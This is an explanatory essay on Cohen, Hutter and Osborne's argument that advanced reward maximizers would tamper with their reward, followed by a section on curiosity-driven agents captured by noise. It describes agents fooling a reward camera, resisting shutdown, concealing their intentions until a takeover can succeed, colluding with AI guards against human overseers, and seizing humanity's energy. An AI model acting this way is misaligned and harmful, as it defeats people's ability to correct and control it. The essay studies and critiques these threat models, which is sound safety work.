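Past rewards can't distinguish between the two models, so how seriously the agent takes the proximal one depends on its initial preference between them. The third assumption is that this preference does not overwhelmingly favor the distal model.

Cohen thinks a chess program would fail this condition. Its distal model is that it gets reward for winning at chess. Its proximal model would be that a computer on a planet called Earth simulates a game of chess, and that reward comes when this computer records a win. A program that has only encountered chess positions would have to invent a great deal to arrive at the proximal model, and would have trouble testing it because it can only move pieces. Cohen expects such a program to assume the distal model without considering the alternative.

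An agent that works in offices or laboratories, by contrast, needs a detailed model of cameras, computers and wires to do its job, so the idea that its reward depends on what a certain camera sees adds little to that model.

The size of this addition matters a great deal. Suppose the agent considers only these two hypotheses and weighs them as AIXI does, halving a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of length. The table uses the same invented rewards as before, 0.8 for honest work and 1 for tampering.

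| Extra length of the proximal model | Its probability | Steps needed to justify a test | Duration at one step per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2 | 8 | 8 seconds |
| 7 bits | About 1 in 130 | 516 | 9 minutes |
| 10 bits | About 1 in 1,000 | 4,100 | 68 minutes |
| 20 bits | About 1 in 1 million | 4.2 million | 49 days |
| 30 bits | About 1 in 1 billion | 4.3 billion | 136 years |

Thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary computer text. A modest difference in complexity could therefore prevent tampering for a lifetime, but designers could rely on it only if they were sure that the difference existed and favored the intended hypothesis. Nobody knows how to measure that difference in a large neural network, where the "length" of a hypothesis has no agreed meaning.

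Designers could try to create the preference on purpose, as Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter do for the agent in the sealed room. Their prior penalizes a model for each unit of memory it uses during a session. A model that tracks events outside the room during the session should need more memory, so a strict enough penalty should make the agent favor models in which those events don't affect its current rewards. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of this outcome approaches 1 as the penalty increases, provided that every sufficiently accurate model in which outside events do affect those rewards needs more memory than the true model.

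The paper's preliminary evidence for that condition comes from the smallest neural network among the above-average solutions to each of ten simulated control tasks. The widest layer had 8 to 20 units for the tasks with two or three variables, and 400 and 1,600 units for the two tasks with 24. Larger environments evidently tend to need larger networks. The paper had no data on the more relevant comparison, between an environment and the same environment with something added. It is also unclear whether a memory penalty would help with the box and the camera, because they are in the same room and the agent has to model both anyway.

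### Telling the agent that some rewards don't count

During training, the designers could hold up the piece of paper themselves, then press a button that tells the agent to disregard the reward it just received. It seems the agent should learn from this that the camera's number isn't what matters.

Cohen answers that the proximal model can be revised to account for the new information, while the distal model stays the same. The revised proximal model says that reward equals the number the camera sees, as long as nobody has pressed the button. For steps on which somebody has pressed it, the model can predict a reward of 0, or anything else consistent with what the agent was told. This model still fits all the data, and an agent that adopted it would want to show the camera a high number and keep people away from the button.

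The exercise still helps, because the new clause makes the proximal model longer. A clause that added 5 bits would make that model about 32 times less likely relative to the distal one. Cohen suggests that enough complications of this sort might stop an agent from considering the proximal model at all, and would like to see research on it. But a single short clause might cover many demonstrations. If the designers press the same button after demonstrations with a paper, a photograph and a mirror, the clause "unless somebody has pressed the button" accounts for all three.

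### The test and its result (assumption 4)

To choose between the models, the agent needs a situation in which they predict different rewards. Suppose the box shows 0.8, and the agent writes a 1 on a piece of paper and puts it between the box and the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.8, and the proximal model predicts 1. The character-recognition program reads the 1 on the paper, and the agent receives a reward of 1.

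This refutes the distal model, at least as a prediction of the rewards the agent receives. The fraction in Bayes' rule, which had been 1 throughout the agent's previous experience, drops to nearly 0. Cohen and Hutter write in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, their summary for general readers in The Conversation, that the agent then concentrates on maximizing the number its camera sees. In a variation from the University of Oxford's statement, a camera rewards the agent when it detects a human smile, and the agent glues a photograph of a smiling person to the lens.

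If the equipment works, the test will show that the reward follows what the camera sees rather than the number on the box. Changing the number on the box affects the reward only by changing what the camera sees, while a change in front of the camera affects the reward even if the box stays the same. Similarly, if the agent intervened further along the chain by sending a false number down the wire, it would find that the reward follows the wire rather than the camera.

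The agent need not go as far as its own memory, though. When the interviewer asked why the agent wouldn't just rewrite its own code, Cohen said that an agent already almost certain of the maximum reward would have little reason to try something new on the computer it runs on, since the attempt might go wrong.

The fourth assumption is that the agent can run the test without giving up much reward. Cohen thinks this very likely, because a clever enough agent with many possible actions can usually find such a test. In the example above, the agent gives up one step's reward to run the test with the sheet of paper. Sometimes it may not have to do anything. If dirt on the lens makes the program read a 3 as an 8, and the agent has another view of the box, it can see which number the reward matched.

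The larger risk to the agent may be that the people watching notice the paper and switch it off permanently. In the earlier example, the test offers an expected gain of 0.002 for each remaining step, while a shutdown would lose the agent 0.8 for each of them. The test therefore lowers the agent's expected reward if the chance of a shutdown is above about 1 in 400. A longer horizon can outweigh the one-step loss from running the test, but not this risk, because more remaining steps increase the possible loss as much as the possible gain. Close supervision could therefore deter an agent that considers the proximal model unlikely, unless it can find a test that looks innocent. Supervision would be a weaker deterrent for an agent that considered both models equally likely, which would accept a risk of up to about 1 in 9.

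The assumption depends on how much the agent expects to lose by experimenting, and that expectation may be wrong. The simplified AIXI that never left its corner would not have picked up the paper either, if it had expected the paper to be a trap. The assumption also fails, as Cohen acknowledges, when the agent's horizon is very short, because the experiment then takes up much of the time the agent cares about.

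What the agent would do to protect a false reading depends on two more assumptions: that it could gain enough power to secure its reward, and that it would defeat people who tried to stop it.

### Can the agent ever settle the question?

The two published abstracts of *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* differ in how strongly they state the result. On the website of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Cohen and colleagues write that an idealized agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". In the British Library's catalogue, they argue more cautiously that, "given a few assumptions", the agent will encounter "a fundamental ambiguity in the data about its goal". In both versions, the agent may suppose that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

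The cautious wording is the better guide to whether an agent would tamper, because that conclusion needs all four assumptions. "Never" and the test that refutes one of the two models appear to conflict, but both can be right, depending on what the agent takes the distal model to be about. Once the paper is in place, the agent can find out that "reward equals the number on the box" is false as a claim about which rewards will arrive. It could still be true as a claim about what people want. Perhaps people do care about the number on the box, and the paper has merely produced a false message. No reward could rule this out, or rule out the alternative that people care about what the camera sees. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues found the same difficulty for agents that treat reward as evidence.

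An agent that maximizes the reward it receives doesn't need to resolve this second ambiguity. It only has to know which actions lead to high rewards, and it can learn that from the paper test.

### Why "misspecified reward" is the wrong diagnosis

Researchers often call this kind of unwanted behavior "specification gaming". In a well-known example, a boat-racing agent circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. The natural conclusion is that the designers should have rewarded something else. Cohen dislikes the term because it suggests that tampering, too, would go away if designers thought harder about what to reward.

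The magic box's number is defined as correct to rule out the possibility that the designers chose the wrong quantity. They still have to send the number to the agent through a camera and a computer, and the agent can interfere with both. The Conversation's article likewise says the problem wouldn't come from evil or foolish operators giving the wrong rewards at the wrong times.

The boat's designers could have rewarded it for finishing the race, but the box's designers have no better number to use, and any number they did use would have to pass through some equipment. One could still call the box's reward misspecified, because its designers wanted to reward the number on the box and built a machine that rewards the number in its memory. But by that standard every physical reward process is misspecified, and the word no longer helps anyone find a better one.

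The reward in the thought experiment would be safe with a different agent. Cohen says that an agent convinced of the distal model would try to raise the number on the box by making the world better, as the designers wanted. It might still seek power to make sure everything went well.

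## From tampering to taking control

A sheet of paper in front of the camera gives the agent full reward only until somebody removes it. The second half of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument is about how an advanced agent would deal with people who might do that. This half relies on two more assumptions, which Cohen explains in the Hear This Idea interview.

Assumption 5 is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably gain lasting control of the process that provides its reward. Cohen calls this taking over the world, and expects a sufficiently advanced agent to find a way to do it if one exists. Assumption 6 is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game, if winning is possible. A game here is any contest whose result depends on what both sides do.

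In their earlier paper about the sealed room, Cohen and colleagues reached the same conclusion for AIXI. Suppose AIXI comes to believe, correctly, that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a computer. If any plan would let it take over the world and set its own reward to the maximum, AIXI would find that plan and carry it out. Assumptions 5 and 6 extend the conclusion to agents that people might actually build.

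### Why editing a memory cell is not enough

One interviewer objects that it would be easier for the agent to edit the memory cell that holds its reward than to take over the world. Cohen accepts this, but replies that people who found out would shut the machine down, perhaps the next day. No model that fits the agent's experience predicts near-maximal long-run reward from the edit alone, so the agent would also have to keep everyone from overwriting the cell or switching off the computer.

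An invented example shows how much a shutdown matters to the agent. Suppose a tampering agent gets a reward of 1 at every step, and at every step there is a chance h that somebody stops it for good. It reaches the next step with probability 1 − h, and it discounts everything from then on by γ. The value V of its position is therefore V = 1 + γ(1 − h)V, which gives

V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h))

| Chance of a shutdown per step | Value at γ = 0.5 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.9999 |
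|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.98 | 50 | 99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.00 | 91 | 909 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.00 | 99 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.00 | 100 | 9,901 |
| 1 in 10 million | 2.00 | 100 | 9,990 |

For the agent with γ of 0.9999, cutting the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 makes its position about nine times as valuable. The agent with γ of 0.5 gains almost nothing from the same reduction.

Suppose that honest work earns 0.8 per step with a shutdown risk of 1 in 10,000, while editing the memory cell earns 1 per step but raises the risk to 1 in 100. For the agent with γ of 0.9999, honest work is worth about 4,000 and the edit only 99. For the agent with γ of 0.5, honest work is worth 1.60 and the edit 1.98, so it edits the cell at once and people catch it. This is partly why short horizons are appealing as a safety measure.

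The interviewers also suggested that the agent might erase its memory of the times it got no reward, or rewrite itself to believe the distal model. Cohen answered that neither would lead to more reward under any model that fits the past data. Rewriting its beliefs would also make the agent discard a hypothesis that might be correct. Having the agent maximize its average reward instead of the sum doesn't help either, since a secure supply of 1s is also the best way to raise the average.

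Formal work on power-seeking supports the claim about shutdown. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues study simplified worlds in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. They prove that, under certain conditions, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and a shutdown removes nearly all options. They write that agents that maximize average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". The theorem covers most possible goals, but we already know a tampering agent's goal, and a shutdown would defeat it. Ring and Orseau's reward maximizer protected its own code for the same reason.

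### Why the agent never has enough protection

Once people can no longer reach the switch, the agent's reward is much safer, but other things could still damage the camera. When the interviewer suggested that the agent might just seal off its surroundings and hold up pieces of paper, Cohen asked what would happen if a comet came. If the agent can raise its chance of getting maximal reward for the next million years from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, it will do so.

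In their article for general readers, which The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter explain what this would mean for people. They argue that more energy can always reduce the risk to the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans, so the agent would want to use all of it to build a fortress around the camera. People would be competing with the agent for "every joule of usable energy on Earth". Cohen and Hutter conclude that if the agent can gain that much power, and if advanced agents beat humans in direct competition, people would have no energy left to survive on. In the interview, Cohen gives growing food as an example of how people would want to use the energy.

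This conclusion combines two claims, that the agent would stop people from interfering and that it would take their last resources, and the example supports the first much better. People who want to switch the agent off are a large risk, so an agent with a long horizon gains a great deal by removing their power to interfere. In the example, this could raise the value of the agent's position from 99 to several thousand. The agent gains far less by taking the last wheat field to build a better comet defense. Cutting the risk from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million adds less than 1% to the value of its position, and the next tenfold cut adds less than 0.1%.

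A perfect maximizer would still take the field, because its reward includes no penalty for doing so. Cohen remarks that people intuitively feel that spending energy is bad, but that it is unclear how to build this feeling into an agent. Even if designers added a penalty for energy use, an agent that controls its reward could remove it.

A real agent would estimate these values with some error. If its estimates were off by 1%, it could not tell whether the extra defense was worth building, so it would have no firm reason to seize the field and no reason to spare it. The argument that competition for energy would drive humans extinct therefore depends on near-perfect maximization, but the argument that the agent would disempower people does not.

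### Would it settle for less?

For many goals, a moderate amount of power may be all that is useful. An agent that forecasts the weather, for example, might have little use for an army. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the objection that AI systems would not seek extreme power because they would gain more from specializing. It finds some merit in the objection, but doubts that massive power would offer too little advantage over moderate power to be worth seeking. The objection is weaker for an agent that wants to protect a camera indefinitely, because almost any kind of power would help.

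Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a more general criticism. Showing that power would help agents achieve many goals does not show that they would pursue it, let alone so far that they permanently disempowered humanity. Agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Thorstad could use more money, but would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare matter too.

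Cohen's agent has no such scruples, because it maximizes a single quantity and people matter to it only if they affect that quantity. But Thorstad also asks why anyone should expect developers to build and deploy agents so indifferent to people. Thorstad argues that language models already understand moral considerations well. In one test, Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

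That answer is good evidence that the model can recognize a terrible plan, but weak evidence about what an agent that chooses actions for their expected reward would do, since such an agent could understand people's objections and still disregard them. Thorstad's criticism therefore bears mainly on whether training will produce reward maximizers, and less on how a reward maximizer would act.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the case that artificial agents will seek power. Tarsney models an agent that maximizes expected utility, and represents ignorance about its final goals by choosing its utility function at random. He concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that this often doesn't help predict what an agent will do, because without knowing its goals we can't always tell which of its options gives it more power. It is more helpful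 for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

Cohen's argument avoids the first difficulty because it specifies the agent's goal, so we can rank the agent's options by how secure they make the reward. The argument also concerns the case where Tarsney finds the prediction most useful, but only if assumption 5 is true.

An agent that did not maximize at all might leave people in charge. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people's ability to override an agent is a disadvantage to it whatever its goal is, but limits the argument to maximizers and near-maximizers that can model human behavior competently. It describes an incentive and does not predict what any particular agent will do. An agent that accepted any plan above a certain level of reward could choose honest work, but it could also choose a takeover, since that would exceed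 the same level.

Limiting the available reward doesn't reliably prevent tampering. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on a signal that represents the satisfaction of needs. The total reward they could collect from this signal had a provable cap. In both tasks, the agents relieved their needs by tampering with the signal instead of solving the task, although solving it was optimal at every setting the researchers checked. A modest penalty for resetting the signal got the agents working on the task again. Designers can therefore sometimes outweigh the incentive to tamper, as long as the agent cannot also tamper with the penalty.

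### Is winning possible?

Assumption 5 has the least support of the six. It is a judgment about the world that no theorem establishes, and whether it holds depends largely on what counts as a "rich enough" set of actions. A chess program has almost no way to affect anyone's control of the switch, while an agent that talks to people and uses the internet has many.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe how an AI system could covertly influence leaders and public opinion, pay people or companies to carry out tasks, or hack critical infrastructure. Until robots are good enough to replace human labor, it would depend on people for electricity and hardware, so it would have to control them rather than eliminate them. They acknowledge that AI may not yet have the intelligence and opportunities to overpower humanity, but consider it dangerous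 to rely on this lasting.

One interviewer pointed out that large and capable groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that taking over the world is very hard. He thought it plausible, though not particularly likely, that sufficiently advanced agents were still 80 years away.

Cohen also doubts that a somewhat less advanced agent would cause a smaller version of the same disaster. If an agent can't take over completely, people will shut it down as soon as it does anything that looks bad, so bad behavior would be a poor way to maximize long-term reward. On this argument, an agent has little reason to misbehave unless it is capable enough to take over completely.

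Assumption 6 seems safer, but it applies only "if winning is possible". Checkers is a draw when both sides play perfectly, so even a perfect player cannot count on beating a good enough opponent. A chess program that plays far better than any human might also lose if it started with only a few pieces, and in a contest over the reward process, people start with control of the switch, the power supply and the buildings. Greater skill will decide the contest only if there is a way to overcome those advantages, which assumption 5 is supposed to establish.

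Ismail (2022), in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence*, extends assumption 6 to contests where cooperation is possible and there may be no clear winner. Ismail calls a machine superhuman if it outperforms a person in at least one game, no person outperforms it in any game, and it can do at least as well as the average human player. The players meet repeatedly and swap roles, so neither benefits from an unfair starting position. Ismail proves that a machine cannot be superhuman in this sense if three other conditions hold:

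- The machine cannot perfectly predict what the person will do.
- The person can see the machine's strategy throughout the game.
- The person chooses the best response to that strategy.

A chess example helps show why the machine cannot be superhuman if all the conditions hold. A player who can consult the opponent's program can copy what it would do as White and as Black, and so at least tie with it over a pair of games. If any one of the conditions fails, the contradiction disappears and the machine can be superhuman.

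The theorem does not refute assumption 6, because people facing a hostile agent would probably not have access to its plans. It also gives no reason to expect that people would win a contest they had to win on the first attempt, without swapping roles. It does give a reason to keep the agent's plans open to inspection and to limit its access to data about the people who oversee it. Ismail makes similar recommendations.

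### Why an agent might behave well until it can win

An agent that intended to tamper would have reason to hide its plans long before it carried them out. Bengio and colleagues compare such an agent to a bear cub whose trainer rewards it with fish. The cub does its tricks, but once it has grown into a grizzly and understands its strength, it can take the fish.

An AI system might have no chance to tamper with its reward during training, when people are watching it closely. It could still adopt a proximal model later and conclude that controlling its reward would bring it more reward than any honest work. If it tampered straight away, people would stop it. It would do better to stay in operation, gain power and conceal its intentions until it had a workable plan for taking over. In the meantime, it might pursue its ordinary rewards only to avoid suspicion. Bengio and colleagues conclude that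 the prospect of tampering alone gives the agent reasons to preserve itself and deceive people now.

Cohen also co-wrote this paper, so it develops the 2022 argument and is not independent support for it. The added step is plausible for an agent that plans far enough ahead, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because we would expect good behavior from both a safe agent and a patient one.

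An agent may get more reward by waiting than by attempting a takeover now. Suppose again, using the same invented numbers, that honest work earns 0.8 per step. An attempted takeover takes no time, earns 1 per step if it succeeds, and leaves the agent with nothing if it fails. If the risk of shutdown is 1 in 10,000 per step both during honest work and after a successful takeover, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 80%. An agent with a 10% chance should keep working honestly, especially if it expects to become more capable.

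Suppose that the developers are about to replace the agent, so the risk during honest work rises to 1 in 100 per step. With γ at 0.9999, honest work is worth 79 and a successful takeover is worth 5,000, so the agent should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 1.6%.

The power to switch an agent off can therefore deter it from tampering or push it into a desperate attempt, depending on whether good behavior would keep it running. Bengio and colleagues likewise expect that an AI system might act without being sure of success if it knew a new version would replace it. They suggest that developers could fake such a situation to make the system reveal its goals, though only with extreme care and in an isolated environment. The test would work only if the system believed it was really going to be replaced.

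### Could other AI systems stop it?

If people are too weak to guard the switch, other AI systems might do it for them. Amodei and colleagues suggested making the reward function an agent that looks for situations the learner rates highly but a person would not. They noted that this agent would have to be more powerful, in a somewhat subtle sense, than the learner.

Cohen replies that the guards would share the incentive to tamper. Guards no more capable than people would make little difference. Much more capable guards that planned over the long term to maximize their own rewards would intervene in those rewards if they could. The agent they were guarding could offer to create a helper agent that would take over the world and give all of them maximal reward forever, as long as the guards let it happen. Cohen sees no reason for them to refuse. Adding guards to watch the guards would not help,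 because every layer could receive the same offer.

But the guards might have a reason to refuse. If a victorious agent would not spare any energy for people, it would have no obvious reason to spare any for a weaker guard that could no longer stop it. Bengio and colleagues say that bargains tend to last while there is a balance of power, and that an AI system would probably keep one with people only until it could take over. A guard would therefore need to check that the helper agent's code protected everyone's reward, which could be difficult if a much more intelligent agent had written it. With the numbers above, a guard that earned 0.8 per step in a secure job should refuse unless it was at least 80% sure that the deal would hold.

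Cohen's reply is stronger when the agents are equally capable, because each can hold the other to the agreement. They would have little to fight over, since a system for deflecting comets would protect both their rewards. Cohen expects them to cooperate and leave people out.

The interviewer then proposed rewarding one agent for thwarting the other. Cohen considers this very unstable, and compares it to two people shooting basketballs from opposite sides of the court and hoping the balls collide above the basket every time. Sooner or later one player will slip, and the other will score. For instance, if the two agents acted mainly by persuading people, an agent that lost people's trust would lose most of its influence. People might be better off for a while if the agent they still trusted was the one guarding them, but it would then have no rival to restrain it.

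Even guards that stayed loyal might not be enough, because attacking can be easier than defending. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a hostile AI system that secretly prepares and releases a lethal virus. Friendly systems might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and production could take months or years.

The shared-incentive argument applies only to guards that pursue long-term reward. Bengio and colleagues propose a guard with no goals of its own. It would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the risk was too high. Such a guard would gain nothing from accepting the offer, but it would still have to recognize a dangerous plan made by a more capable agent.

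## Agents that seek information, and why noise can capture them

An agent with no reward signal has no reward to secure, but removing the signal did not keep Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents away from the delusion box. Their fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, did stay away. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) had introduced this kind of agent as a model of intelligence that needs no teacher, because its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. Whether it escapes the problem depends on how it measures knowledge, and two of the simplest measures count random noise as knowledge.

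### Why a knowledge seeker would leave the box alone

Ring and Orseau measure an agent's knowledge by what it has ruled out. If ρ(h) is the total starting weight of the deterministic programs that fit the history h, the agent's utility is −ρ(h), so its utility rises as it eliminates more weight. The agent counts only its utility at one step a fixed distance ahead, so it will accept learning little for a while if it will know more by that step.

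Inside the box, the agent can learn that it lives in a world with a delusion box, but not which of those worlds it is in. In the earlier invented example, all such worlds together had a probability of 2^(−10) and the true world had 2^(−1000). An agent that only watches its own program's output can never get its utility above −2^(−10), or about −0.001. By studying the rest of the world, it can get much closer to 0. Even this small gain is enough to guide the agent's choices, because it has nothing else to maximize. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal agent "will not consistently use the delusion box", which still allows it to use the box now and then. Their argument covers an agent that plans with full knowledge of how its environment works, and they expect an agent that has to learn this to behave similarly.

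Hibbard (2015) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the argument depends on an unstated assumption that the box's programs cannot produce all observations at random with equal probability. An ordinary program can't, but a program connected to a device that tosses fair coins could. Each toss would then rule out about half of the agent's remaining hypotheses, because a deterministic program fits a run of tosses only if it happens to contain the right sequence. After about 990 tosses, ρ would fall from 2^(−10) to 2^(−1000). The agent would score as well as if it had identified the true world, and it could keep improving its score by tossing more coins.

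### Three measures of knowledge

The coin causes trouble because none of the agent's hypotheses allows for chance. The obvious repair is to let each hypothesis ν give a probability ν(e) to the next observation e, instead of predicting one observation with certainty. If the agent gives hypothesis ν a probability of w(ν), its overall prediction is the weighted average

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compare three knowledge-seeking agents that differ only in their utility functions:

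- **Square:** u = −ξ(e), minus the probability that the agent gave to what it then observed.
- **Shannon:** u = −log₂ ξ(e), minus the logarithm of that probability.
- **Kullback-Leibler:** u = H(w before e) − H(w after e), the fall in the agent's uncertainty between hypotheses.

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the agent is sure of one hypothesis and 1 when the agent gives two hypotheses a probability of one half each. The third agent's utility is the information gain.

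In a deterministic world, all three are reasonable measures of learning. Every hypothesis there gives each observation a probability of either 0 or 1, so an observation can surprise the agent only if the agent was unsure which hypothesis was right. Once hypotheses can include chance, an agent may fail to predict an observation either because it is ignorant or because the world is noisy. For the Shannon agent, the two parts simply add up:

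expected surprise = expected information gain + expected noise

H(ξ) = Σ w(ν) KL(ν‖ξ) + Σ w(ν) H(ν). The Kullback-Leibler divergence in the first sum measures how far a hypothesis's predictions differ from the agent's overall prediction. The second sum is the randomness that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. The Shannon agent maximizes both sums together, whereas the Kullback-Leibler agent maximizes only the first. The Square agent also mixes ignorance with noise, but its utility doesn't split as neatly into two parts.

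### A tile with 256 symbols

Suppose an agent knows that a tile shows one of 256 symbols, chosen afresh with equal probability at every step. Before each step, the agent gives each symbol a probability of 1/256. The table compares the tile with a blank wall and with a closed cupboard that is equally likely to be empty or full.

| What the agent looks at | Square | Shannon | Kullback-Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|
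| A familiar blank wall | −1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The cupboard, first look | −0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The cupboard, second look | −1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The tile, every look | −0.004 | 8 bits | 0 bits |

The Shannon agent earns log₂ 256 = 8 bits every time it looks at the tile. It would have to open eight new cupboards at every step to do as well. With a discount factor of 0.99, staring at the tile forever is worth 800 bits. The Square agent also prefers the tile to the cupboard, since the tile gives it −0.004 and the cupboard gives it −0.5.

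The Kullback-Leibler agent would show some interest in the tile at first, because it doesn't yet know that the tile is random. If it thinks the tile is equally likely to be random or stuck on one particular symbol, it can expect to gain about 0.98 bits from the first look. Once it sees any other symbol, it knows the tile is random and has nothing more to learn from it. If it also had to learn how often each symbol appears, it would keep gaining information, but in smaller and smaller amounts.

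Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) show in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that this holds generally: the Kullback-Leibler agent does not treat noise as information. It also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, and it avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. This agent therefore no longer needs Hibbard's condition. If a delusion box contained a coin, the agent would lose interest in the box once it understood the coin.

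### Hooked on noise

*AIXIjs*, the software demonstration with the agent that never left its corner, includes an experiment called "Hooked on noise". Its author, John Aslanides, put a noisy tile next to the agent's starting position in a grid 10 squares wide. The tile produced random observations from a set so large that each one was less likely than anything the agent expected to find by exploring. The Square and Shannon agents stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly, while the Kullback-Leibler agent ignored it and explored normally.

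Aslanides built that grid as a trap, so the result illustrates the formulas but doesn't show how often an agent would meet such a trap by accident. A second experiment is more informative on this point because it had no noisy tile, only a dispenser that gave a reward on 75% of the steps an agent spent there. Once the agents had found the dispenser, it was the only unpredictable thing left in the grid, and just 0.81 bits per step was enough to keep the Square and Shannon agents there.

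How much this reduced their exploration depended on what they believed about the grid. When an agent knew the layout and had only to find a single dispenser, the Kullback-Leibler agent visited 77% of the reachable squares in 200 steps, on average over 50 runs, and the other two visited about 66%. The Kullback-Leibler agent didn't visit more because it had nothing left to learn once it found the dispenser. Every action then had zero value, so it wandered at random. When the agents had to learn about each square separately, the averages were 99% for Kullback-Leibler, 87% for Square and 73% for Shannon.

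*AIXIjs* attributes the gap between the last two to the Shannon agent's utility, which has no upper limit. The agent gets more utility from less likely observations, so it tends to chase very rare events. The planning program also needs the range of possible utilities. This is −1 to 0 for the Square agent, but Aslanides and colleagues had to pick an arbitrary maximum for the Shannon agent.

The Square and Shannon agents also collected more reward than an AIXI-like agent that was trying to collect it. The dispenser was the grid's only source of both noise and reward, so their fixation on it also brought them reward. This does not explain why they did better than the AIXI-like agent, which no agent with the same starting beliefs should beat on average. Aslanides could not rule out a bug.

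### The noisy television

These agents calculate with explicit lists of hypotheses, which is impractical for a robot with a camera. Practical curiosity methods usually train a neural network to predict what the agent will see next, and give the agent a bonus for the network's errors. The agent goes where the predictions are bad, and the network learns from what the agent finds there. The errors then shrink, and the agent moves on. On a source of pure noise, though, the errors never shrink, so the bonus acts much like the Shannon agent's utility.

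In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues gave curious agents a "noisy TV" and an action that changed the channel. *Satisfied, Not Solving* reports that the TV drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to collect the task's reward. It also compares the TV to a button that tampers with a reward, since both give the agent control over a source of reward that doesn't help with the task.

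A well-known alternative is random network distillation. The agent's network is trained to match the output of a second network, whose random connections never change. Its errors are large for unfamiliar pictures and small for familiar ones, so they indicate novelty. A screen of random pixels can still capture the agent, even though the task has a definite right answer for each picture, because the screen almost never shows the same picture twice and so nearly every picture is novel. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that this method fails in much the same way as a plain bonus for prediction error when the agent can see the television's pixels.

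*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an agent that gets a bonus for novelty with one trained to reach a single goal without that bonus. The agent with the bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the television. It also visited 91% of the possible states, against 36% for the other agent, but many of those states differed only in the picture on the television, so the higher percentage doesn't mean it explored better. The television had a modest effect on the task itself, lowering the success rate by about 11% for the agent with the bonus and about 8% for the other.

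A more direct remedy is to give the agent a bonus when its predictions improve and no bonus when its errors stay the same. This approximates rewarding information gain, since noise offers no lasting improvement in prediction. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes such a method, which monitors learning progress.

Progress is hard to measure from a few noisy observations, because prediction error can fall by chance. *Curiosity-Critic* tested a progress-based reward that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 and found that it gave false rewards for noisy cells. By the end of training, an agent using it predicted worse on average than one that explored at random. The paper's own method, which adds a neural network called a critic, reached a prediction error of 3.0 more than 21,000 steps sooner than the older one, which took 34,400 steps. Noise therefore remains a practical problem even for designers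 who reward the right quantity, because they have to estimate that quantity.

### An alarm that may never ring

Noise can also lead an agent to permanently give up information. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine with an alarm that rings once, after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it chooses one of two modes and can't switch later. In "inspect" mode, the machine immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns off its display. In "play" mode, the machine doesn't reveal this, but its display keeps showing digits and random colors when the agent presses buttons. The agent can listen for the alarm in either mode and already knows the rule that governs the display.

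Inspecting is clearly the better way to learn. After inspecting, an agent can still reproduce the display's behavior by following the known rule and tossing coins. If it plays instead, it can't work out the answer about the alarm, because however long the alarm stays silent, it could still ring later.

The Shannon and Square agents nevertheless choose to play, whatever their discount factor. The Shannon agent gets 2 bits from the machine's first response in either mode, because all four possible responses look equally likely to it. One of those bits is about the alarm in inspect mode, while both are noise in play mode. But in play mode, the working display then supplies another bit at every second step.

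Other common measures of curiosity fail too. An agent rewarded for observations it has rarely seen also chooses to play if it counts its bonus over 64 steps or more. So does an agent that maximizes empowerment, which *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) defines as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations. This agent avoids inspecting because that would switch off the digits and end its influence over them, not because noise attracts it.

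*Satisfied, Not Solving* lists information gain among the objectives that fail in this environment, but that failure is much milder. An agent that maximizes information gain inspects the machine if it discounts future gains at all or counts them only up to a finite cutoff. If it adds up its gains over unlimited time without discounting, it has no preference between the modes, because listening alone will on average eventually remove all 2 bits of its initial uncertainty about the alarm. This indifference is a weakness in the objective, but it doesn't draw the agent toward noise.

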